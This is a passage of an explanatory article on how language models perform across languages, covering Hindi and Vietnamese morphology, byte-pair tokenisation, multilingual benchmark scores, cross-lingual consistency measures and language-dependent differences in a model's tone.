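# Cross-lingual reliability of large language models: how differences in words and word structure change model behaviour

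## How do English, Hindi and Vietnamese differ, and how does a model read them?

Cross-lingual reliability is the degree to which a large language model works equally well and gives equivalent answers across languages. A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large amount of it, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by June 2026, people who mainly use a language other than English made up more than half of the active adult users on ChatGPT's individual plans. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic were the most common of these languages, while Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had grown the most in relative terms since July 2023. The same question asked in two languages can get answers that differ in accuracy, content, tone and price. Some of the reasons lie in the languages themselves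 and others in how the model handles text. Telling them apart requires knowing how languages differ and what happens to a sentence before the model processes it.

English, Hindi and Vietnamese are useful to compare. Hindi is distantly related to English but has many more word endings and a different script. Vietnamese is unrelated to English, though it also uses the Latin alphabet, and it has no grammatical endings.

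### How the three languages build words

Morphology is the way a language builds words from smaller meaningful parts, which linguists call morphemes. *Painted* has two, *paint* and *-ed*. Since the nineteenth century, linguists have classified languages by how they build words. In an isolating language such as Vietnamese, words hardly change form, and separate small words express what endings express in other languages. In a fusional language such as Hindi, a single ending carries several meanings. An agglutinative language such as Turkish chains many endings with one meaning each. For example, *evlerinizden*, "from your houses", consists of *ev* (house), *-ler* (plural), *-iniz* (your) and *-den* (from).

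Here is one short sentence in the three languages.

| Language | Sentence | Word by word |
|---|---|---|
| English | The boy ate bread | the · boy · eat (past) · bread |
| Hindi | लड़के ने रोटी खाई (*laṛke ne roṭī khāī*) | boy (oblique case) · marker of the doer · bread (feminine) · eat (past, feminine singular) |
| Vietnamese | Cậu bé đã ăn bánh mì | boy · past marker · eat · bread |

A Hindi dictionary lists "boy" as *laṛkā*. It becomes *laṛke* here because *ne*, which marks the doer of a completed action, requires the noun before it to be in the oblique case, the form Hindi nouns take before such markers. The other two cases are the direct, for plain subjects and objects, and the vocative, for calling to someone. *Laṛke* is also the ordinary plural, "boys", so its last vowel marks masculine gender together with either "singular, oblique" or "plural, direct", and readers use context to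 tell which. "Boys" in the oblique is *laṛkõ*. Other nouns change less, such as *peṛ* ("tree"), which changes only in the oblique plural and the vocative plural.

The verb *khāī* ("ate") is feminine, although a boy did the eating, because it agrees with *roṭī* ("bread"). Every Hindi noun has a gender, and in a completed past with *ne* the verb agrees with an unmarked object. If the boy had eaten a banana (*kelā*, masculine), the verb would be *khāyā*. In the present tense, the verb agrees with its subject: *laṛkā roṭī khātā hai* for a boy who eats bread, *laṛkī roṭī khātī hai* for a girl. A model that writes Hindi therefore has to use the gender of a noun elsewhere in the sentence to choose the right verb ending.

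Vietnamese verbs do not change form, so *ăn* can mean "eat", "eats", "ate" or "eaten". The separate word *đã* before the verb marks the past, though speakers often drop it when the time is clear, and *sẽ* in the same position marks the future. Word boundaries are harder to identify, because Vietnamese spelling puts spaces between syllables rather than between words. *Cậu bé* ("boy") and *bánh mì* ("bread") are one word each, so *Cậu bé đã ăn bánh mì* has four words but six syllables separated by spaces. A program that treats every space as a word boundary will miscount the words, and any "per word" statistic will then measure something different in Vietnamese than in English.

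The three types are matters of degree, and most languages mix them. English fuses the past tense into the verb in *ate* but marks the future with a separate word in *will eat*, as Vietnamese does. Hindi has fused endings, but *ne* is a separate word. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024) explains that researchers keep the coarse labels largely because earlier studies used them, and it describes the underlying properties as gradient.

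*Inflectional Synthesis of the Verb*, Bickel and Nichols' chapter in the World Atlas of Language Structures, counts the grammatical categories expressed by the most heavily inflected verb form in each of 145 languages. Vietnamese scores 0. English scores 2, for agreement (*-s*) and tense (*-ed*), and Koasati, an Indigenous language of the southern United States, scores 13. Their entry *Hindi / Inflectional Synthesis of the Verb* gives Hindi two to three, the same band as English. Hindi shares this band, despite forms like *khāī*, because agreement with the subject counts once, however many features it involves. The English *-s* therefore counts as much as a Hindi ending that shows gender and number. The shared band means that verbs in the two languages express about as many kinds of information, not that they have about as many forms.

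Oncevay, Ataman and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Synthesis and Fusion and their Impact on Machine Translation*, used two finer measures from the linguist Thomas Payne. Synthesis is the number of morphemes divided by the number of words, so a purely isolating text scores 1. Fusion is the share of boundaries between pieces of meaning that are not visible in the word, and runs from 0 (agglutinative) to 1 (fusional). In Spanish *habló*, "he or she talked", the ending *-ó* carries five features: mood, person, number, tense and aspect. The boundary between stem and ending is visible, but the four boundaries among the features are not, so the word scores 4/5, or 0.8. The infinitive *hablar* scores 0. One passage of ordinary English scores only 1/8, which is highly agglutinative by this measure, because nearly all its boundaries are visible, as in *trike-s*.

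Bickel and Nichols raise a deeper objection to the scale in *Fusion of Selected Inflectional Formatives*. It combines three properties that need not go together: how tightly a marker attaches to its word, how many meanings it carries, and whether it varies from one class of words to another. Even the textbook Turkish suffix varies in form. The past ending is *-ti* in *git-ti* ("went"), *-di* in *gel-di* ("came") and *-tı* in *yap-tı* ("did"). A linguist counts these as one ending, but a program that matches strings of characters counts them as three.

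### Letters and bytes

A computer stores text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. UTF-8, the usual encoding, uses one to four bytes per character, and unaccented Latin letters take one byte each.

Vietnamese adds two kinds of marks to the Latin alphabet. Some make new letters, such as ă, â, đ and ơ. Others show the tone of the syllable. A vowel can carry both, as in ậ, where the hat makes the letter â and the dot below marks the tone. A plain letter takes one byte, while đ, ă and é take two and ậ takes three.

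In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, each consonant letter has a built-in *a*, and an attached sign replaces that vowel with another, so क is *ka* and के is *ke*. A reader sees के as one unit, but the computer stores it as a consonant and a vowel sign, at three bytes each. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes this for the script in general. The word लड़के looks like three units but is usually stored as five characters, or 15 bytes, because the dot under the second letter counts as its own character.

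Without a full stop, the whole English sentence has 17 characters and takes up 17 bytes. The Hindi sentence also has 17 characters but takes up 45 bytes, and the Vietnamese one has 20 characters and takes up 28 bytes. The byte premium, which is the number of bytes divided by the number in the English version, is about 2.6 for Hindi and 1.6 for Vietnamese in this example. One sentence is not enough to estimate it for a whole language.

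### How byte-pair encoding cuts text into tokens

In most cases, a separate program called the tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, so the model does not work directly on letters or on these bytes. A token may be a word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. The tokeniser replaces each token with a number from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and the model learns what each number tends to mean from the numbers around it. These numbers do not preserve spelling, so *low* and *lower* might be two unrelated numbers whose connection the model has to learn.

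The most common way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, a method introduced in 1994 for compressing files. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to split words into smaller units. Translation systems of the time typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and could not produce any others. This caused the most trouble in languages that form long words freely. Hugging Face's guide *Tokenization algorithms* lists byte-pair encoding as the most popular method in the company's widely used library of language models, with Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 among the models that use it.

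The procedure is short enough to do by hand. Take the toy corpus that Sennrich and colleagues put in their code: *low* five times, *lower* twice, *newest* six times and *widest* three times. Start with every word as a row of single bytes. Count how often each pair of neighbours occurs inside a word, join the most frequent pair into a new token, and count again. (Their version also adds an end-of-word symbol, which makes no difference to the point here.)

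| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low |

The count of nine in the first row comes from six occurrences of *newest* and three of *widest*. The pair s + t also occurs nine times, and ties usually go to the pair that appeared first. The tokeniser applies the four joins in the same order to any new text. For example, *lowest* never occurred in the corpus, but the joins turn its six bytes, l-o-w-e-s-t, into l-o-w-es-t, then l-o-w-est, then lo-w-est, and finally low-est. The two resulting tokens happen to be the word's two morphemes.

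None of the four rules applies to *newer*, so it stays split into five single bytes, even though it is as regular a form as *lowest*. The method relies on frequency and uses no grammar. When Oncevay and colleagues ran it with a vocabulary of 64,000 on words that linguists had already divided into morphemes, it kept only half of the single-morpheme English words whole, and 29% of the German ones.

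Building a real vocabulary means repeating the same loop many thousands of times. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens: 256 single bytes, 50,000 joins and one marker for the end of a text. Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* shows a problem with starting from characters instead of bytes. Its toy vocabulary has no letter m, so the tokeniser has to replace the first letter of *mug* with an "unknown" token. A vocabulary that includes all 256 bytes can represent text in any script without unknown tokens, though it may split the text into very small pieces.

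### Why other languages come out in smaller pieces

If we add the Hindi word लड़के to the toy corpus once, the first four joins stay the same. The next three join the remaining pairs in *newest*, which occur six times each. At that point *newest* is one token and लड़के is still 15. The eighth join is the first to change the Hindi word. Four of the five signs in लड़के begin with the same two bytes, so that pair occurs four times and becomes a token, which shortens the word to 11 tokens. The new token is the beginning of many Devanagari signs but lacks the byte that tells them apart, so it does not represent a letter.

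Something similar happens when a vocabulary of 50,000 or 200,000 tokens comes mostly from English text. English sequences are the most frequent, so they use up most of the joins. Hindi also needs two joins just to make one sign whole. Shani and colleagues report this pattern in vocabularies shared by many languages: Latin-script languages with plenty of text get longer, more informative tokens, while many other scripts are left with short fragments, some of which split a character. Little of this comes from Hindi grammar. If the vocabulary is built mostly from Hindi text, whole Hindi words become tokens, while *newest* may stay in fragments. A language's tokenisation premium, which is how many more tokens it needs than English for the same text, therefore depends on the tokeniser as well as the language.

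Vietnamese is written with spaces between syllables, and standard byte-pair encoding never joins text across a space. It therefore cannot make a two-syllable word such as *bánh mì* a single token, however often the word occurs.

### What could make a model behave differently

If a model answers a question correctly in English but wrongly in Hindi, the simplest explanation is that it was trained on far less Hindi text. Amounts of text are hard to compare across languages, because ten megabytes of Hindi hold less content than ten megabytes of English. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) describes how the training data for Goldfish, a suite of small single-language models, was adjusted for this difference. A language that needs three times as many bytes as English to express the same content got 30 megabytes of text where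 English got 10.

Two languages can have equal amounts of text and still cover different things. If the answer to a question about a village council in Bihar appears only in Hindi newspapers, more English text will not supply it. Likewise, much of what is written about American tax law appears only in English, and more Hindi text will not supply it.

Tokenisation can itself harm performance by splitting words in unhelpful places and by using up more of the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. Morphology is a separate possible cause of poor performance, though the two are easy to confuse. Hindi has several forms of "boy" (*laṛkā*, *laṛke*, *laṛkõ* and *laṛko*), so each form is rarer than the English word, however the tokeniser splits it. Researchers disagree about how much this matters by itself. Vietnamese is a useful check because its words have no inflected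 endings, so such endings cannot explain a model's poor performance in Vietnamese.

Vocabulary and script affect how well a model can apply what it learns in one language to another. Hindi borrowed the English word *train*, and speakers can hear the connection, but ट्रेन and *train* share no bytes. Languages with the same alphabet often spell names and borrowed words alike, which gives a model a visible link between the languages.

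Sometimes the model's behaviour hardly differs between languages, and flawed measurement creates the apparent difference. A translator may have garbled the Hindi question. The score may depend on how many tokens the text is split into, or the texts may come from news in one language and from religious books in another. Poelman and colleagues list six such pitfalls in studies of morphology alone, including the choice of languages, how researchers group them, and the ratio of vocabulary size to training data.

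Hindi differs from English in amount of text, subject matter, script and word endings all at once, so researchers cannot tell from a gap in scores which difference is responsible. Shani and colleagues conclude from their survey that gaps often shrink once researchers even out segmentation, encoding and the amount of content a model receives, and that design choices therefore explain much of the difficulty. Poelman and colleagues think some of the studies behind that view have confounds too. Separating the causes requires experiments that change one thing at a time. For instance, spelling Hindi in Latin letters changes the script and the bytes but keeps every word ending. Changing the tokeniser splits the same text into different pieces.

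## Does a model give the same answer to the same question in different languages?

Researchers usually compare a model's performance across languages by translating an exam and comparing the model's scores in each language. The exam is nearly always MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions written in English and covering 57 subjects. The strongest models now do almost as well on it in Hindi as in English.

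Researchers use the term cross-lingual consistency for whether a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages. It is separate from accuracy. A model can give the same wrong answer in every language, or be right equally often in two languages but on different questions.

### How accurate models are in each language

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists scores for current Claude models on Global-MMLU, a version of the MMLU exam in 42 languages. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.4% in Hindi and 98.5% in Yoruba, a West African language with relatively little digital text. Claude Haiku 5.5, a lighter model, reaches 96.6% in Hindi and 87.0% in Yoruba. If both models answered 90% of the questions correctly in English, Fable would answer about 89% correctly in Yoruba and Haiku about 78%.

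The list covers fourteen languages besides English. Vietnamese is not among them, although Global-MMLU includes it.

Anthropic left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model did not answer, up to 1.7% of the questions for any one score. Fable's shortfall is smaller than that in every language, so the ranking of its languages may mean little. Haiku's 13-point shortfall in Yoruba is much too large to come from missing questions. Anthropic also ran the models at their highest reasoning setting, and the gaps could be wider with less reasoning.

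In 2025 Anthropic published a similar list for its models of the time, using a different translation of the exam that professional translators had produced for OpenAI in fourteen languages. The table below shows a strong and a light model from each list.

| Language | Claude Fable 5.2 (2026, Global-MMLU) | Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026, Global-MMLU) | Claude Opus 4 (2025, OpenAI's translation) | Claude Haiku 3.5 (2025, OpenAI's translation) |
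|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 94.6% |
| German | 99.5% | 97.4% | 97.1% | 92.5% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 96.6% | 96.7% | 80.1% |
| Bengali | 99.2% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 72.9% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 94.0% | 89.5% | 64.7% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 87.0% | 78.9% | 46.1% |

Because the translations differ between years, nobody can say how much of the rise in Yoruba from 78.9% to 98.5% is due to better models. Comparisons within one year are safer. In 2025, the light model scored about 3 points lower than the strong one in Spanish and 33 points lower in Yoruba. In 2026, the gaps were about 2 and 12 points. Speakers of the languages with the least text therefore lose the most when they use a light model.

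Haiku 3.5's score of 46.1% in Yoruba is relative to its English score, so its actual accuracy was lower. If it answered 75% of the questions correctly in English, it answered about 35% correctly in Yoruba, while random guessing among four options would get 25%.

Other developers usually publish a single average over all languages, often on MMMLU, OpenAI's translated exam. In Google's November 2025 comparison, which Kellogg (2025) reproduced in *Bluesky Thread*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 91.0%. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* now includes an October 2026 entry for a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports about the same score on the translated exam for GPT-5.2 Thinking as for GPT-5 Thinking.

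Google DeepMind reports 88.4% for the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, an open-weight model that anyone can download, and 67.4% for E2B, a much smaller version. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.

These averages are raw scores, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figures, which are percentages of the English score. They can also hide a low score in one language. An average of 91.8% over fourteen languages could come from thirteen at 93% and one at 76%.

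The choice of languages in existing benchmarks may also make models look better at low-resource languages than they are. The evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, which used machine translation to put tests of four tasks into 198 languages. Machine-translated tests are not fully reliable either, but they give some information about languages that would otherwise go untested.

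### Equal scores, different answers

A model can get the same score in two languages while giving different answers. For example, it might get 90 out of 100 multiple-choice questions right in both English and Hindi. If it misses the same ten questions in both languages and picks the same wrong options, its answers agree on all 100. If the ten it misses in Hindi are all questions it got right in English, its answers agree on only 80.

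A useful point in between is the agreement that would arise if errors in one language had nothing to do with errors in the other. The model would then be right in both languages on 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the questions. It would be wrong in both on 1%. With three wrong options to choose from, it would land on the same one a third of the time, which adds another 0.3 points. In general, for accuracies *a* and *b* and *k* options:

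expected agreement = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) / (*k* − 1)

The next table applies this to an exam with four options. The highest possible agreement is 100% in every row.

| Accuracy in both languages | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 33% |
| 70% | 40% | 52% |
| 90% | 80% | 81% |
| 98% | 96% | 96% |

If a model scores 98% in each of two languages, its answers must agree on at least 96% of the questions, so an exam this easy can hardly distinguish a consistent model from an inconsistent one. At 50% accuracy in each language, agreement could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. High agreement on an easy exam is therefore weak evidence of consistency on harder questions, which the model more often gets wrong.

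People who speak two languages can catch some of a model's errors by asking the same question in both. If the question has only one correct answer and the model's answers conflict, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that the answers are right, because the model may have learned a mistake once and repeated it in both languages.

### Agreement beyond what accuracy explains

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, used a measure called κp ("kappa p") that takes out the agreement due to accuracy alone. Two of the paper's co-authors had helped to design it for comparing different models, and Mishra and colleagues used it to compare one model's answers in two languages:

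κp = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κp of 0 means the answers agree only as often as they would if the errors in the two languages were independent, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose a model is 90% accurate in both English and Hindi and its answers agree on 95% of the questions. The formula above gives an expected agreement of 0.813, so κp is (0.95 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.73. If the model is only 50% accurate in both languages and its answers still agree on 95% of the questions, κp rises to about 0.93 because more of the agreement has to come from shared mistakes.

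Older statistics such as Cohen's κ estimate chance agreement from how often each side picks each option, regardless of which option is correct. In a six-question example from Mishra and colleagues, both sides get the same five questions right and give different wrong answers to the sixth. Cohen's κ is 0.71, but the paper puts κp at about 0.45 because two accurate sides would share most of those correct answers anyway.

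One study tested eight small open-weight models on 13,844 questions from Global-MMLU in each of 20 languages, including English, Hindi and Vietnamese. The abstract gives the number of subjects covered as 47, but the appendix lists all 57. Four of the models were Google Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and four were Alibaba Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion.

Average κp across languages rose with model size and accuracy. Its correlation with each was 0.79, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The trend is clear, but it comes from eight models, none of which was close to the strongest available even in 2025. Mishra and colleagues suggest that larger models may have trained on more text in low-resource languages, but they could not check because the developers have not released the training data.

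Answers agreed more across languages in mathematics, physics and computer science than in philosophy, psychology and sociology. Mishra and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that cultural norms affect the second group more. Another explanation is that translation leaves numbers and equations unchanged, so the Hindi and English versions of a physics question differ less than those of a philosophy question.

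Mishra and colleagues' most surprising result is that each model's answers were more alike across languages than they were like another model's answers in the same language. On this evidence, switching from Gemma to Qwen changes the pattern of answers more than switching from English to Hindi does. Part of this difference could come from comparing models of very different sizes, such as 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, so they repeated the comparison using only the closest-sized model from the other family. The result held, except that the difference for the smallest Qwen model falls just short of statistical significance when Cohen's κ replaces κp.

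Different models also agreed more often in languages with more Wikipedia articles. Mishra and colleagues used the number of articles as a proxy for the amount of digital text in a language, and the correlation between agreement and the logarithm of that number was 0.92. The answer to a question is therefore more likely to depend on the choice of model in Amharic than in English.

κp has an awkward feature, which comes from its use of probabilities. For each question, a model gives every option a probability, and κp counts how often two answers would match if someone drew them at random from those probabilities. In another example from Mishra and colleagues, there are three options and both sides put 50% on the correct one. One side puts 45% on the first wrong option and 5% on the second, and the other side does the reverse. The top choice is the same every time, so Cohen's κ is a perfect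 1. The probability of a match is only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.45, or 0.295, against an expected 0.375. This gives a κp of −0.13.

Mishra and colleagues find the negative score reasonable, since the two sides would make opposite mistakes. But if the two sets of probabilities are identical, the probability of a match becomes 0.455, and κp is still only 0.13. A model that behaved identically in two languages would therefore score close to zero because it spreads its probability over several options.

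If larger models put more probability on their top choice, κp would rise with size even if the models were no more consistent. This probably doesn't explain the whole trend, because Cohen's κ uses only the top choices and also rises with size (a correlation of 0.89). But Cohen's κ is imperfect too, because it tends to be higher for accurate models. Consistency does seem to rise with size, but neither measure shows how steeply.

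### The same question asked twice

The same arithmetic affects anyone who compares single answers from a chatbot. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Suppose it answers a question with A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time in every language. Two answers will then match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), whether both are in English or one is in English and the other in Hindi. A researcher who asked once in each language would see disagreement in the other 32% of cases and could easily blame the language for all of it.

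Cross-lingual agreement reflects both the effect of language and the ordinary variation between repeated answers. To separate the two, researchers can repeat the question in English and measure how often the English answers agree with one another. If they agree 68% of the time, and English agrees with Hindi 60% of the time, the change of language accounts for 8 percentage points. Mishra and colleagues compared languages with one another and models with one another, but did not compare either result with the agreement among repeated answers in the same language.

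Campese and Lauriola come closer to such a baseline in *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*. They translated each question and also reworded it several times within a language. For example, someone who wants to know the calories in a cucumber might type a full sentence, a chatty request or just *calories cucumber*. A reliable model should give the same figure each time, a property Campese and Lauriola call coherence.

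The study used 1,000 factual questions in English, half from SimpleQA and half from PopQA-TP, two existing sets of short-answer questions. Three large models each wrote three versions of every question in each of six languages (English, Italian, German, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese), for a total of 54 versions per question. The main results use only the 18 versions written by one of these models, Mistral Large 3. Eleven open-weight models, with 3.8 to 235 billion parameters, then answered the questions in ten words or fewer.

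To compare the answers, a separate program called LaBSE turned each one into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The coherence score is the average similarity over all pairs of answers to the same question:

coherence = average over questions of [ average over pairs of similarity(answer *i*, answer *j*) ]

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Campese and Lauriola report it multiplied by 100, so identical answers score 100. The table shows seven of the eleven models. GPT-OSS is OpenAI's family of open-weight models, and Apertus is a family of open models built for many languages.

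| Model | Accuracy, all languages | Coherence in English | Coherence in Vietnamese | Coherence, all languages together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 31.6% | 49.1 | 56.5 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 80B | 35.1% | 57.2 | 59.9 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 41.3% | 55.0 | 55.1 | 46.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 29.2% | 44.5 | 44.4 | 41.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.9% | 55.0 | 52.5 | 49.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 31.5% | 57.3 | 59.6 | 51.6 |
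| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 28.9% | 44.0 | 38.6 | 38.6 |

Every model's coherence score within English is far below 100, so rewording a question without translating it is enough to change many answers.

Combining all six languages lowers the score slightly further. For each of the eleven models, the combined score is 1.4 to 8.0 points below the average of its six single-language scores. The 18 versions of a question give 153 possible pairs of answers, and 135 of these pair answers from different languages, so the combined score should mostly reflect cross-lingual similarity. Even this small drop may exaggerate the effect of language, because LaBSE can rate a person's name in Latin letters and in Chinese characters as less similar than the same name written twice in Latin letters.

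Most of the inconsistency in this experiment therefore seems to come from question wording and guesswork, and a smaller part from the change of language. The experiment tested short factual answers in six languages that all have a good deal of digital text, so the result may not hold for a language with less, such as Yoruba.

### Why bigger or more accurate models are not always more coherent

A separate measure of coherence is useful only if coherence does not simply follow accuracy. Campese and Lauriola found that, across all languages, coherence had a correlation of 0.39 with accuracy and 0.42 with model size. With only eleven models, correlations this weak can easily arise by chance. In English alone, the correlation with accuracy was stronger, at 0.64.

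Accuracy and coherence do not always rise together as models get larger. Accuracy barely changed from GPT-OSS 20B to GPT-OSS 120B, while coherence rose by almost 9 points. From Qwen3 80B to Qwen3 235B, accuracy rose by 6 points but coherence fell by 3. Campese and Lauriola suggest that the largest Qwen model words its answers in more varied ways. If so, some of the drop in coherence is harmless, because answers such as *October 1994* and *4 October 1994* have different embeddings but the difference would seldom mislead anyone.

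All four Qwen3 models had their highest coherence in Vietnamese. Campese and Lauriola conjecture that this is because Vietnamese words do not change form, which leaves fewer ways to vary a question or an answer. They also note that the pattern does not hold for other models. Vietnamese had the lowest coherence of the six languages for Phi-4 3.8B, Apertus 8B and DeepSeek-R1. All eleven models received the same Vietnamese questions, so a simple effect of Vietnamese grammar should have shown up in more than one or two model families. The way Alibaba trained Qwen3 seems a more likely cause.

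The ranking also depends on the measure. For the Qwen3 models, Campese and Lauriola counted how many of nine versions of a question each model got right. They treated a model as coherent if it got all nine right or all nine wrong, but not if it got four right. By this measure, Qwen3 235B was most coherent in English, Chinese and Japanese, and Vietnamese was among its three least coherent languages. In the main results, the model was least accurate in Chinese and Japanese, so it may look coherent in those languages partly because it gets all nine versions of a question wrong.

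Campese and Lauriola argue that a model that answers one version of a question correctly has the knowledge to answer all nine, so the questions it answers correctly in only some versions show how much accuracy better training could recover. This is plausible for a rare album title but less convincing where a lucky guess is likely. Their instructions forced models to guess by requiring a best answer and forbidding the reply "Unknown". Accuracy was between about 20% and 47% in every language, so most answers were wrong, and wrong guesses vary more than correct answers do. A model allowed to reply "Unknown" could give that same answer in every language for many of these questions.

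Errors in the reworded questions also lower coherence. In one Chinese version, the course of a river became an academic course, so a reliable model should answer it differently from the original. About 98% of the English versions kept the original meaning according to an automatic check, compared with 96% in Vietnamese and 93% in Chinese and Japanese. If the errors are independent, about 11% of Vietnamese–Chinese comparisons involve questions that no longer mean the same thing. Campese and Lauriola checked samples by hand only in English and Italian.

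### Comparing long answers

People usually ask chatbots questions such as how to treat a burn or whether a landlord can keep a deposit, rather than asking them to choose between four options or stop after ten words. A good answer to such questions can take many forms. *Found in Translation* (Gupta, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method for these questions that needs no answer key, called "translate then evaluate".

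The idea is to bring the answers into one language before comparing them. A researcher asks the question in English and keeps the answer, then asks it in Hindi and translates the Hindi answer into English. An automatic measure compares the two English texts. In its simplest form, the score for Hindi is:

consistency = average over questions of similarity(English answer, English translation of the Hindi answer)

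Suppose the question is how to treat a minor burn. The English answer advises cooling the burn under running water for twenty minutes, covering it loosely, and seeing a doctor if it is larger than the person's hand. The translated Hindi answer includes the cooling and covering but omits the advice about seeing a doctor. What each answer says is correct, and a multiple-choice exam would not detect the difference, although the missing advice could matter more to the person with the burn than anything the two answers share.

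Gupta and colleagues developed the method because human-marked answers in many languages are expensive to collect, and because open-ended questions often have more than one right answer. They used it to compare the information and empathy in popular models' answers across thirty languages. The answers were markedly inconsistent, with the worst shortfalls in certain language families and scripts. The work first appeared in May 2025, and developers have since replaced the models it tested several times.

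The weak point of the method is the translator. Suppose the Hindi answer to a question about radium includes *usne 1898 mẽ reḍiyam kī khoj kī*. This can mean either "he" or "she discovered radium in 1898", because the pronoun has no gender and the verb agrees with *khoj* ("discovery") rather than with the discoverer. If the translator writes "he" and the English answer uses "she", the comparison will show a disagreement about Marie Curie's gender that the translation introduced.

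Translation can also hide real differences. A fluent system may turn clumsy or ambiguous Hindi into clear English, so the score is higher than a Hindi reader would give the original. Translation tends to be worst in the languages with the least text, where the models being tested are also likely to be weakest. A low score in such a language could therefore come from a bad translation or a bad answer.

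Errors in translation or in the similarity measure can make matching answers appear to disagree. To estimate these errors, researchers can translate an English answer into Hindi and back, then compare the result with the original. The model answered only once, so any loss of similarity comes from translation or the measure. To account for ordinary variation between answers as well, they can ask the question twice in English, translate the second answer into Hindi and back, and compare it with the first. If the model's Hindi answer scores as high as that second English answer, there is no sign that the language changed the response.

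## Do a model's tone, judgements and refusals change with the language?

A model's tone, judgements and refusals can all change when someone makes the same request in another language. This can affect requests with no single correct answer, such as feedback on a business plan or an opinion on a political leader, as well as requests that a model should refuse. The change is large in some models and tasks and barely noticeable in others.

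### Tone in real conversations

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, from July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations in which someone gave Claude a subjective task. There are about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7) and language (the 20 most common on Claude.ai). The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the conversations come from two weeks in May 2026.

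The scoring began with 3,307 value terms, such as "encouragement" and "accuracy", that Huang, Durmus and colleagues collected from earlier Claude conversations. Anthropic merged them into 339 values, and Sonnet 4.6 marked each one as present or absent in every conversation. A statistical method then produced four axes based on which values tend to occur together. Warm responses, for example, are often encouraging too, and less often rigorous.

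| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end | Languages leaning each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | accommodation, respect for preferences | responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic; English |
| Warmth–rigour | encouragement, positive framing | accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth–brevity | nuance, critical thinking | brevity, compliance | English; Arabic |
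| Candour–execution | honesty, intellectual humility | results, optimisation | Dutch; Indonesian |

Claude's responses varied most between languages on two scales: warmth versus rigour, and candour versus execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more humour and polite language and more often affirmed people's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence.

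With about 15,000 conversations per language, even a lean of a few hundredths of a standard deviation would be distinguishable from chance, so a statistically clear difference can still be small. For scale, Anthropic's figures show Sonnet 4.6 averaging 0.14 standard deviations towards deference on the first axis and Opus 4.7 averaging 0.24 towards caution. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ.

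People who write to Claude in Hindi also differ from those who write in Russian. If Hindi conversations were more often about family quarrels and Russian ones about contracts, Claude would seem warmer in Hindi even if the language had no effect. Anthropic therefore adjusted the scores to account for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed. The four axes explain about 15% of the remaining variation.

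The adjustment addresses the simplest version of the objection but does not rule out others. Two conversations can both count as business advice even if one user sends a nervous paragraph about a first shop and the other sends a spreadsheet. Anthropic suggests that age, profession and region may also shape Claude's responses, and the adjustment does not directly include them.

The labels could also be biased, since a Claude model assigned them. Hindi makes a writer choose between polite and familiar words for "you", and the labelling model might count the polite one as warmth. Anthropic checked the labels on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but, according to The Decoder, does not rule out remaining bias.

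### When only the language of the request changes

Sending the same request in several languages removes differences between users from the comparison. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, Baluta (2026) sent 12 prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times in each of six languages (English, French, German, Italian, Romanian and Spanish), collecting 216 responses in one week of April 2026.

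French answers averaged 266 words, about 30% more than the German average of 205. This is partly because German often writes as one word what French writes as several. "Gradient descent", for example, is *Gradientenabstieg* in German and *descente de gradient* in French. A French answer can therefore have more words without containing more information.

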